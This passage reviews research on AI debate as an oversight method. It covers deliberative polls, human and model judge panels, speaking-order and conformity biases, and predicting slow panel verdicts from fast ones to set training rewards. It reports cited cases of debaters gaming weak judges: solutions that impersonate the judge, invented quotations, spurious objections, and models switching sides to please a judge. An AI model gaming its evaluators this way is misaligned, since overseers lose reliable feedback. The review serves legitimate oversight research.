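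An earlier experiment separated discussion more cleanly from the rest of the procedure. *Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports on 133 people from around New Haven, Connecticut, who met in 2002 to discuss expanding a local airport and a plan for towns to share tax revenue from new commercial developments. Half the groups started with the airport and half with revenue sharing, and everyone answered a survey before changing topics. By then they had all received the same briefing materials and mixed with one another, but each person had formally discussed only one issue.

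People who had discussed revenue sharing changed their opinions about it dramatically, while those who had not yet discussed it did not, according to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. Discussing the airport had a smaller effect, probably because people had already heard most of the arguments. The local newspaper had published 74 articles about the airport in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

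Most judges would be as unprepared for the kidney case as these participants were for revenue sharing, so discussion might change many of their verdicts. A lab could also copy the New Haven design by having half its judges discuss the kidney first and the other half discuss a nursing-home place first, so that each half serves as the control group for the other.

### Who attends and who marks the results

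Of the 1,032 people who completed the first interview, 133 (about 13%) took part in Farrar and colleagues' study. People with little interest in the topic or less education are less likely to attend, even when organisers pay them. If people who enjoy hearing other opinions are more willing to give up a weekend, their changes of mind will exaggerate how much everyone else would change theirs. A control group solves this problem only if its members would also have agreed to attend. The New Haven experiment avoided it by comparing attendees with each other.

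Fishkin and colleagues reply that participants in Dallas and the control group began with similar political knowledge on five of seven questions. The two groups were also about equally likely to think that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. This is reassuring about knowledge and open-mindedness, but people who give the same survey answers may still differ in how easily a weekend of discussion persuades them.

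The researchers who organise deliberative polls have also done most of the work evaluating them. Fishkin owns the trademark "Deliberative Polling", which supports research at his centre in Stanford, and he is an author of nearly every study of the method described here. The organisers choose the proposals, the experts and the measures of success. In a later poll on climate policy, for example, the rule used in Dallas to identify polarised questions would have left only nine. The researchers relaxed the rule to include 27 and said that the results from the smaller set were similar but noisier.

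In the method's defence, the organisers have people with opposing views check the briefings, use NORC to recruit samples, and publish their data so that critics can repeat the analysis. They have also reported unfavourable results, such as the reversal of opinions after Dallas. The town-hall study provides evidence about a similar format run by a different organisation.

None of this tests whether a different but equally reasonable briefing would have led people to different opinions. The organisers could ask two teams with opposing views each to prepare a briefing and choose experts, then randomly assign participants to one or the other. If both halves reached similar opinions, the choice of briefing would be much less likely to have caused the change. A lab should do the same before using a panel's considered opinion about the kidney as a standard for judging quicker verdicts.

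### Software that moderates and mediates

Deliberative polls take a lot of participants' time. If each of the five topics in Dallas took two 90-minute sessions, the 523 people who finished spent about 7,800 hours in sessions, or nearly 170 hours for each of the 47 proposals. Meeting online saves travel costs, and software can replace the moderators.

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, describes the climate poll, which they held online in 2021 with 962 participants in 104 groups and a control group of 661. An AI-assisted platform ran the video discussions. It gave each speaker 45 seconds at a time, prompted quiet members to contribute and intervened when someone was abusive. The groups themselves decided by vote whether they had covered the arguments and were ready to move on.

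Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. On many questions, Republican support for action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Participants who became more worried about the climate, or more convinced that it was a serious problem, also tended to change their policy views more. We would expect this if they were responding to reasons, but the researchers measured all these changes at the same time, so they can't show which came first.

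A year later, participants who thought climate change very important were more likely to want a Democratic Congress than people in the control group who thought the same, and those who thought it unimportant were less likely to want one. The researchers found no such difference for crime, which the groups had not discussed. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people in other polls had rated human moderators. But the experiment had no human-moderated groups for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the software affected the quality of people's thinking.

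Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine plays a larger part in the discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, asked people in small groups in Britain to write down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements that it predicted the group would endorse. The members criticised the most popular draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

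Views within the groups also became more alike, and support for the majority position grew. Persuasion might explain this, but conformity would have the same effect. The model's task was to find wording that members would endorse, and people can endorse a statement because it is vague enough to suit everyone. In the kidney case, a group might agree that both need and waiting time matter without getting any closer to choosing a patient.

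The revised statements did take account of the minority's criticisms, so a lab could use such a model for the narrower task of drafting the minority statement that each panel of judges would read before its final vote. The lab would have to check that the model did not add arguments of its own, particularly if it was a copy of one of the debaters.

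## Experiments in which judges read AI debates: rebuttals and panels

A debate judge usually spends a few minutes reading two AI systems argue for opposite answers, whereas people in a deliberative poll spend a weekend questioning experts and talking to each other. Some researchers have varied the number of rounds in these debates or had several judges decide together. These experiments test two of the proxies for a considered verdict, though nearly always on questions with known answers.

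### Does another turn help?

In the earliest experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people hard reading-comprehension questions along with arguments for competing answers. These judges were not measurably more accurate with either one or two turns of argument. In later experiments, debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. Kenton and colleagues found more mixed results when the debaters had no such advantage. Debaters who quote from a hidden text are passing on information, so we can't tell from these gains whether judges benefit from seeing each side answer the other.

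Some early studies also compared debate with a weak baseline. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer with no opponent. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that the AI judge in one earlier study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. His team then trained a better-calibrated judge and still found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, while stronger consultants did not.

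Few researchers have tested what a rebuttal adds by removing only that turn. The clearest test is in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference in these three, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time.

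Debate did not help in the other two combinations, with or without rebuttals. The critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge often stopped checking the solution once the critic had responded. One judge had worked through the problem on its own in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% under debate.

Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from a rebuttal with their ordinary judge model. They then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fifty words, and with this judge the rebuttal helped. Critics had learned to invent quotations and errors, which easily swayed the judge, and the reply seemed to direct it back to the mathematics. But the replies also used capital letters and accusations, so they were not good examples of argument.

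These two results suggest that a rebuttal matters most when the judge can't check a criticism herself. Once Alice points out that "six Christmases" just means six years, the judge can see that this is right, and Bob's reply adds little. If Alice says instead that hospitals routinely pass over the patient who has waited longest, the judge can't tell whether this is true and needs to hear from Bob.

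Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* reports a less consistent effect. The team generated many solutions to each of 28 problems and selected those that a judge model rated highly after a debate. Adding a rebuttal made the selected solutions more accurate for programming and visual puzzles, but less accurate for formal mathematical proofs. The team also let the solver think for as many extra words as a debate would have used, to check whether length alone explained the gains. Debate did better than extra thinking on programming and visual puzzles, but worse on the proofs.

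Other researchers have varied the number of complete rounds. Extra rounds add length and repetition as well as replies. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) measured how well an AI judge's safety ratings agreed with reference labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.57 without a debate, 0.70 after one round, 0.73 after three and 0.72 after five. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tested two models on questions about cultural norms and got the best accuracy, 79.7%, from a single round. With more rounds, one of the models sometimes stopped making progress. In *MADRAG* (2026), where an AI judge scored essays, a second round made the scores much worse.

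Judges usually gain most from the first reply and little after about three rounds. But every judge in these experiments on rounds was a model, and only the questions about cultural norms come close to moral ones. Rebuttals also don't cancel the effect of presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), rhetorical style moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average, even though both sides had a rebuttal.

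A lab could isolate the effect of rebuttals in the kidney case by having Alice and Bob write simultaneously in each of three rounds, then randomly splitting the judges into three equal groups. One group would read all three rounds, another only the first two, and the last the first two plus a restatement as long as the missing rebuttals, to control for length. The debaters shouldn't know that some judges will stop early, or they may make their best points sooner. If the rebuttals work as intended, they should reduce a planted flaw's influence on judges more than the restatement does.

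### Judges with opposite beliefs

Judges usually come to a debate with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. They gave an answer, went through three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and answered again. They could ask questions during the rounds, and the AI systems could cite sources. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

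| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges but only five for sceptics, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

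Consultancy did harm largely because judges gave up correct answers. Among mainstream judges who started out right, 36% were wrong after a consultancy, compared with 13% after a debate. Some would probably have switched anyway. Even when the consultant argued for the correct answer they already held, 9% ended up wrong. Much of the switching after debates may therefore be the ordinary inconsistency of people answering any question twice.

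Judges' accuracy depended heavily on which side the consultant was randomly assigned to argue. Going by the figures that Rahman and colleagues report, judges ended with the right answer about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for it and about 37% when the consultant argued against it. A lab could measure this dependence in a moral consultancy without knowing the right answer. If the woman gets the kidney far more often when the consultant is randomly assigned to argue for her, the verdicts mainly reflect the assignment.

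### 507 people and ten little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues ran the most useful experiments for comparing debate, discussion and voting among human judges. The experiments covered ten little-known subjects, including mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules) and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said what they believed about the subject in general, for example whether anyone had built aircraft that fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

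These are the results for the procedures that asked about the same statements before and after:

| Procedure | Right at first | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
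| Debate, then majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Debate, then vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 19 went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Of the 80 who took part in a consultancy, 16 improved and 18 got worse. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence rating from 57 to 73, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

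The size of debate's advantage is uncertain. Judges in the debate condition happened to start ten points lower than those in the consultancy condition, so they had more room to improve, and some would probably have done better on a second attempt anyway. With groups this small, chance could explain the gap between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%. The direction of the changes is harder to dismiss, and it matches what Rahman and colleagues found on a different subject.

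Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned, much as the tracking test for related cases would require. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same subject. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They chose the true statement 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing, although Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that the benefit transfers. People who had started with the correct general belief did slightly worse on the new question than on the original one.

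### Discussing the debate or just voting

In the discussion experiment, groups of two to four people read the debate and then talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part, and the groups didn't have to reach agreement. Only 13 of the 127 participants changed their answer during the discussion, six to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71, so a lab that used confidence to measure the quality of its judges' thinking would have concluded that the discussion helped.

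These discussions probably failed to help because the participants had all read the same short debate about an unfamiliar subject and had little to teach each other. People judging the kidney case might have more to contribute, but they might also have more opportunities to give in to the majority, as people did in the conformity experiments.

In the table, voting looks more successful than discussion mainly because the voting groups started lower, at 43%. The two methods ended almost level, at 62.5% for majority voting and 62.2% for discussion. These figures are not directly comparable, because the voting figures are the share of groups that were right, while the discussion figures are the share of individuals. Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups after the experiments, by putting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes.

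In the three experiments that supplied the votes, about 59% of individual judges were right after the debate. If three judges are each right 59% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what happened. Voting therefore seems to have reduced only random error. It could do the same for moral verdicts, but it would not remove a bias that most of the judges share.

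Weighting the votes by confidence raised the result to 65.3%, or 47 of the 72 groups right instead of 45. The weighting had some basis, since people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. Nobody can check this relationship for a moral question. Someone may be certain about the kidney because she has considered both patients carefully, or because she has never questioned her first reaction. Consultancy also made judges confident without making them more accurate, so confidence is least useful when a skilful speaker has just created it.

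### When the judges are models

Panels of people cost too much for most of a training run, so a lab would want AI judges instead. The evidence on whether debate helps AI judges is mixed. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges profiles modelled on different kinds of people. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that chance could explain, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

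The models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold a true or false general belief about the subject. This let the researchers build panels with a known majority. In the simplest version, they assigned one belief to two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and the other belief to a third copy. The three read a debate, gave their verdicts, and then discussed the question over three rounds.

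When the copies did not have to agree, 25% of judges in the minority changed their verdict during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When they had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges switched and only 5% of majority judges did. The consensus requirement reduced the share of panels that were right from 49% to 44%. Nearly all of the drop came from panels given a majority with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82% as some that had been right agreed on the wrong answer.

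Some minority judges switch because the majority has better reasons. To see whether that explained the pattern, Carro and colleagues compared minority judges who were right with those who were wrong. They also compared panels of identical models with mixed panels drawn from five models, each playing a different demographic profile:

| Panel, with no need to agree | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
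|---|---|---|
| Three identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical judges, judges were more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. The opposite was true in mixed panels, though the evidence that mixing made the difference is strong only for seven-judge panels. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. With seven identical judges, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which may be chance.

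The mixed panels varied in both their models and their assigned profiles, so we can't tell which kind of variety helped. The assigned beliefs are also artificial. Each judge had instructions to answer from its assigned point of view, but to change its mind if the debate offered strong enough reasons. A judge that changed its mind may have been weighing the second instruction against the first instead of weighing the evidence.

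Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably improve any of the procedures. Copies of one model share most of their errors, so a lab would do better to replace some copies with other models than to add more copies. Voting without discussion gave the best results among panels of identical models, but the gains were small enough to be due to chance. Carro and colleagues did not test voting without discussion on mixed panels.

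### The advantage of speaking last

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, studied debates on subjective questions. Four models debated 145 questions, most of them moral, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. In one format the debaters took turns, so the second always saw the first's argument before replying. In five of the six pairings of models, the judge favoured whoever spoke second by a much larger margin than chance would explain.

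This finding matters more for moral debates than the experiments on facts do, because the researchers could detect the bias without knowing any right answers. The bias also means that giving Alice a turn after Bob's would only pass the advantage to her. A lab can deal with this by having both debaters write at the same time and swapping the reading order, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026.

Speaking order can have a different effect when the speakers are trying to agree. *When Order Matters* (2026) finds that groups of three models answering in sequence are biased towards the first speaker. In a pilot test on 50 difficult science questions, accuracy and unanimity rose quickly over the first few rounds and levelled off by the fourth. A panel of judges could avoid this bias by exchanging written opinions simultaneously, as Carro and colleagues' AI panels did.

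### Moral debates without an answer key

The debates on subjective questions also suggest that the judge's own opinion decided many of the results. For each question, the judge saw 24 versions of the simultaneous debate, with different debaters and both orders of presentation. On average, it gave the same answer about 85% of the time. It may have been following its prior opinion, as the researchers suggest, but its answers may also have been consistent because some positions are easier to defend, such as that a personal trainer shouldn't lie about his qualifications.

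The selection of questions probably made the verdicts look more stable than they would be in hard cases. The researchers began with 300 questions and dropped any on which rewording changed the opinion of at least one of the four debaters. A lab would most need help with the kind of question they dropped.

Debaters won more often when they argued for what they already believed. The researchers read this as support for the assumption behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But models trained in similar ways may share moral opinions, so debaters arguing for their own view may often have been arguing for the judge's view too. A separate model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, and rated those that went against their beliefs as clearer and more relevant. If its ratings are accurate, the better arguments often lost,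 which makes shared opinions a more plausible explanation.

Before some debates, each model read a description of a judge whose values conflicted with its own, then chose which side to defend. Models often abandoned their own position for the one the judge seemed likely to favour. A lab that rewards considered verdicts should therefore tell its debaters as little as possible about who will judge them.

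*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* also suggests that results depend heavily on the choice of model. Pairs of models discussed everyday dilemmas from Reddit until they agreed or ran out of rounds, with no separate judge. Before any discussion, a GPT model found the poster not at fault in 79% to 85% of cases, compared with 51% to 56% for Claude and Gemini models. Most pairs agreed immediately and had nothing to debate. When one model gave way after a disagreement, there was no answer key to show whether it had learned something or simply conceded.

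For this reason, Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their 2026 experiments and plan to study them separately with different measures. Their results also show that counting changed opinions can mislead. Consultancy changed the answers of 34 out of 80 people, and debate changed those of 23 out of 92. Without an answer key, consultancy would have looked like the better way to make people think. Rahman and colleagues likewise found more changes of mind after consultancy than after debate in both groups of judges.

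The gains in accuracy may therefore not carry over to moral questions. Debate helped people judge claims about mirror life because the facts supported one side, and a debater defending a false statement had to explain them away. In the kidney case, both sides can be entirely truthful, and the judge has to decide how much a promise weighs against years of life. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective domains it may be much harder for a judge model to tell sound reasoning from merely persuasive arguments.

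Effects that don't depend on which side is right are more likely to carry over to moral debates. The last speaker's advantage has already appeared in a test on mostly moral questions. The pull of the majority and the extra confidence that comes from discussion will probably carry over too, since neither depended on which answer was correct, even when there was a correct answer. Moral debates also contain claims that a judge can check. Elasky and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that debate could help by breaking a vague judgment into smaller claims. Bob's argument about the promise depends partly on whether the hospital told patients that waiting would count, and whether they made plans on that basis. A lab could score its judges on these factual points and see whether a rebuttal or a panel improves their answers. But a judge who gets them all right may still give the promise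 more or less weight than she would on reflection.

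## Training a model to predict slow verdicts from fast ones

Slow verdicts, such as those of a panel or of a judge who has waited a week, take too much time or labor to collect for most debates in a training run. A lab could instead collect them for a small random sample of its debates and train a model to predict them for the rest.

### Asking one time in a hundred

Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed AI debate, worked out much of this idea on his blog. In *Implementing our considered judgment* he imagines spending a few days on a question with the help of an oracle, which instantly tells him his considered judgment on any other question. The definition looks circular, but he makes it precise. Let *J* be a function that answers questions, and let *R*(*J*) stand for the answers he would give after a few days with *J* to consult. Then *J* reflects his considered judgment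 if

*J* = *R*(*J*)

The equation expresses reflective equilibrium, the state in which further reflection changes nothing. A theorem guarantees that at least one such *J* exists, provided its answers can be partly random, but not that its answers are good. Christiano describes a possible "virus", an answer that leads anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever question they are working on. This would satisfy the equation. He also grants that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction.

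A machine could approximate *J* without taking up all his time. He would answer a random 1% of questions, and the machine would predict what he would have said on the others. *Human in the counterfactual loop*, another of his essays, adapts this to systems that have to act quickly. The system acts on the predicted feedback every time, so the real feedback can arrive long afterwards and can come from a group, which suits a lab that uses panels or a week's delay. The predictor must not know in advance which cases a person will see. In a debate, the debaters must not know either, or they could mislead only in the cases nobody checks.

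Christiano found a flaw in his first version. A predictor trained on questions drawn at random from all possible strings of text would see almost nothing but meaningless ones, so it could answer 99.999% correctly while getting every real question wrong. He proposes training it on the kinds of questions the machine is actually asking. A lab should likewise take its slow sample from the debates its models are producing, not from a medical ethics textbook. *Efficient feedback* points out that a system's answers change as it learns, so people have to keep rating new ones. The lab therefore has to keep taking new samples.

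*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar problem, in which a system sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts. It has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the true reward, and when they stop predicting it. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner usually just glances at the room. Hiding the mess under the rug would satisfy a glance but not a careful inspection, so a robot trained on the predicted results of careful inspections should have no reason to do it.

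Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, successfully trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots using people's feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. But the systems were trained to match people's comparisons, and the study had no slower judgments for those comparisons to predict.

### What a 2% sample would cost

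Suppose a judge reads the kidney debate and votes at once, and other judges do the same for every other debate. The lab then picks 2% of the debates at random and gives each to a panel of five, who discuss it and vote in private. It uses these cases to train a predictor of the panel's votes from the debate and the fast vote. If the predictor estimates that 70% of a panel would favour the woman in the kidney debate, Alice receives a reward of 0.7 and Bob 0.3, whether or not a panel ever sees their debate. As training continues, the lab sends 2% of the new debates to panels and uses their votes to check and retrain the predictor.

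The following comparison of judging time uses invented figures of 100,000 debates, six minutes per fast verdict, and three person-hours per panel verdict.

| | Hours on fast verdicts | Hours on panels | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A panel for every debate | 0 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| A fast verdict for every debate, a panel for 2% | 10,000 | 6,000 | 16,000 |

The sample cuts the cost by about 95%. Two thousand panels are also enough to measure the predictor's overall accuracy. If it picks the panel's winner in 85% of the sampled debates, its true accuracy is probably within two percentage points of that. The sample is much less useful for finding rare problems, since only about 20 panels would see a trick that debaters use in 1% of debates.

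The lab could learn more from each panel by choosing debates on which the predictor is unsure. But these debates are harder than average, so the lab should measure accuracy on a separate random sample.

### 25,000 judgments under time limits

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested whether fast judgments help to predict slow ones. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments on two tasks. In one, they estimated whether a quantity was above or below a given figure, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true and could search online. A third task, in which researchers rated how useful machine-learning papers were to them, was closest to a value judgment, but too few volunteers took part.

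People gave each answer as a probability, and could revise it twice. For the estimates they had 15 seconds, then another 60, then another 180. For the political statements the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The algorithms had to predict the final answers, and Evans and colleagues scored them by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual probability. To imitate a lab that can afford few slow judgments, they also hid all but 3% of the slow answers during training:

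| Method | Political statements, all slow answers | Political statements, 3% | Estimates, all slow answers | Estimates, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Filling in gaps, as in film recommendations | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
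| Always predict certainty in the true answer | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

With only 3% of the slow answers, the film-recommendation method kept about three-quarters of its advantage over always predicting 50%. This is encouraging for a lab with few slow answers, but the advantage was small to begin with. Predicting people's answers is also very different from predicting the truth. In the last row of the table, predicting that people would always be sure of the right answer did much worse than always predicting 50%.

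Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. Half the participants in each task answered five questions or fewer, so real differences between people were hard to tell from noise. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn from the wording. The researchers recommended tasks that need more thought, richer answers than a single probability, and questions that are not only about facts. A panel's verdict on the kidney would meet all three conditions if the panel also gave its reasons.

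The test was also harder than a lab's task would be. Evans and colleagues usually had the model predict a person's slow answer without seeing that person's fast answer to the same question, whereas a lab would have a fast verdict on every debate.

In the earlier pilot described in Evans's slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a mix of quick and slower judgments trained better predictors than mostly the quickest judgments did, for the same total human time. This result is relevant to how a lab should divide its budget. On political statements, however, people became more confident as the minutes passed, but their squared error tended to rise because they were often confident and wrong. A model that accurately predicted their slow answers would have reproduced that overconfidence.

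### Could a language model do without the slow sample?

The algorithms of 2018 could make little use of a question's text, but a current language model can read the whole kidney debate. Three studies from 2026 suggest that a lab would still get poor results if it skipped the panels and asked the model what people would conclude after discussion.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They gave six models (including two versions of GPT-6) the age, sex, province, occupation and party of 498 respondents to the poll's first survey. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six.

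| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel in favour of resuming construction | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Simulated panels, lowest to highest of six models | 29% to 89% | 34% to 63% | 31% to 49% |

All six simulated panels ended up opposing the reactors, although every model could state the real panel's recommendation when asked. The simulated discussions looked good, with members answering each other's points and often changing sides. But when Jang and colleagues had the same simulated citizens write for three rounds without seeing anyone else's words, the final results differed from those of the debates by at most nine percentage points. Telling the models each person's real first answer brought the results closer to the real panel's, mostly because the simulated people then stuck to those answers.

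Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from the America in One Room weekend in Dallas. Real participants became slightly less hostile to the other party, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After a balanced briefing, participants simulated by GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile. Three other models produced a shift in the right direction that was five to seven times too large, and a fifth produced almost none. The comparison is not quite fair, because the real participants also spent the weekend talking to people from the other party, though adding simulated peers' responses gave similar results. A control condition provides stronger evidence against the simulations. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, simulated participants became 0.75 points less hostile with both of the models tested. Any lab that uses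 simulated judges should include a similar irrelevant text to measure how much of the change is unrelated to the arguments.

Models also mispredict how people influence each other. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026), 12 models imitated 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and then had a chance to revise their own. Eleven of the models moved towards the others' ratings more consistently than the people had, and their predictions of how much each person would change were only weakly related to the actual changes. Jang and colleagues found an opposite error with arguments. Their models changed sides less often when an argument came from a fellow participant than when it had no named source. A simulated panel could therefore be swayed too much by the vote count and too little by arguments.

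None of these three studies trained a model on real people's slow verdicts. Their failures are therefore evidence against skipping the collection of slow verdicts, but they don't show whether a model could learn from them. Existing polls could supply some training data. *DeliberationBench* (2026) gathered before-and-after results on 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, as a standard for judging how conversations with language models shift people's views. But a model trained on these results would learn what Americans conclude about voting rules and energy after a particular briefing, which may not help much in predicting verdicts about kidneys.

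### Whatever the panel measures, the predictor learns

A predictor trained to minimise squared error aims for the average slow verdict on debates of a given kind. Random noise mostly cancels in that average, so a prediction can be better than a single slow verdict. The systematic parts of the earlier model of a judge's lean remain:

predicted lean = considered verdict + lasting bias + average social pressure + average fatigue

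If panels meet at the end of the day, the predictor learns to predict the verdicts of tired panels. The lab can partly correct for this if it has assigned panels to random times and recorded those times, by using the predictor to estimate what a panel would have said first thing in the morning. It can correct for the speakers' order by averaging the predictions for both orders. Conformity is harder to remove afterwards, so the lab should train on private votes cast on a later day instead of votes cast in the room.

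High accuracy can hide all of these problems. In Kalven and Zeisel's juries, for example, anybody who knew the first ballot could have predicted the verdict about nine times in ten. A lab that chose whichever slow procedure was easiest to predict might end up with panels that follow their initial majority. A lab should compare its predictor with one that repeats the fast verdict, and look separately at debates where the slow verdict was different. Even there, it can't expect to predict random changes. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, models of the least stable participants usually did worse the further ahead they predicted.

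Christiano suggested a more direct comparison of how well a machine and a person deciding quickly predict the result of long deliberation. If the machine does no better than a judge who has just read the debate, the lab gains nothing by using it.

### Debaters that train against the predictor

Evans warns in slides that training on an easily collected signal may work at first, but that the results may later diverge from the slow judgments the signal stands in for. Kenton and colleagues observed this in their mathematics experiments when they trained a model, without an opponent, to write solutions that a weaker judge would accept. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Over the whole run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

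Training a critic alongside the solver kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the correct answers determined the reward, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. More importantly for a lab without an answer key, accuracy stayed near its peak, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less. A fixed critic did not help, so the critic apparently has to keep learning.

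The critic could also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though they acknowledge that this can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They report that a similar study by Wells and colleagues, published around the same time, also improved the solver's accuracy, but that its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

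A model that predicts slow verdicts would be another imperfect judge, and debate protects less against its errors on moral questions than in mathematics, where a critic can defeat a bluff by pointing to the faulty step. If the model overvalues arguments that end with an image, a debater may do better by adding one than by explaining what is wrong with the opponent's image. Both debaters then use them and each still wins about half the time, so the rewards don't reveal the problem.

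Fresh panels could reveal a fall in the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the predictor picks the panel's winner in 88% of ordinary debates but only 60% of those that end on a vivid image (these figures are also invented). When 10% of debates end this way, its overall accuracy is 85%. When training has raised that share to 90%, its accuracy is 63%, although the predictor hasn't changed. If the lab tested the predictor only on debates saved from the start of training, the lab would still measure 85%.

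The first verdicts from such a check arrive after a week. If a training run lasts two weeks and the debaters pick up a trick as quickly as Kenton and colleagues' solver did, most debates will already contain it by the fourth or fifth day. The lab could train in short stages and wait for the delayed verdicts between stages, or use same-day panels as an early warning and keep the delayed verdicts for retraining.

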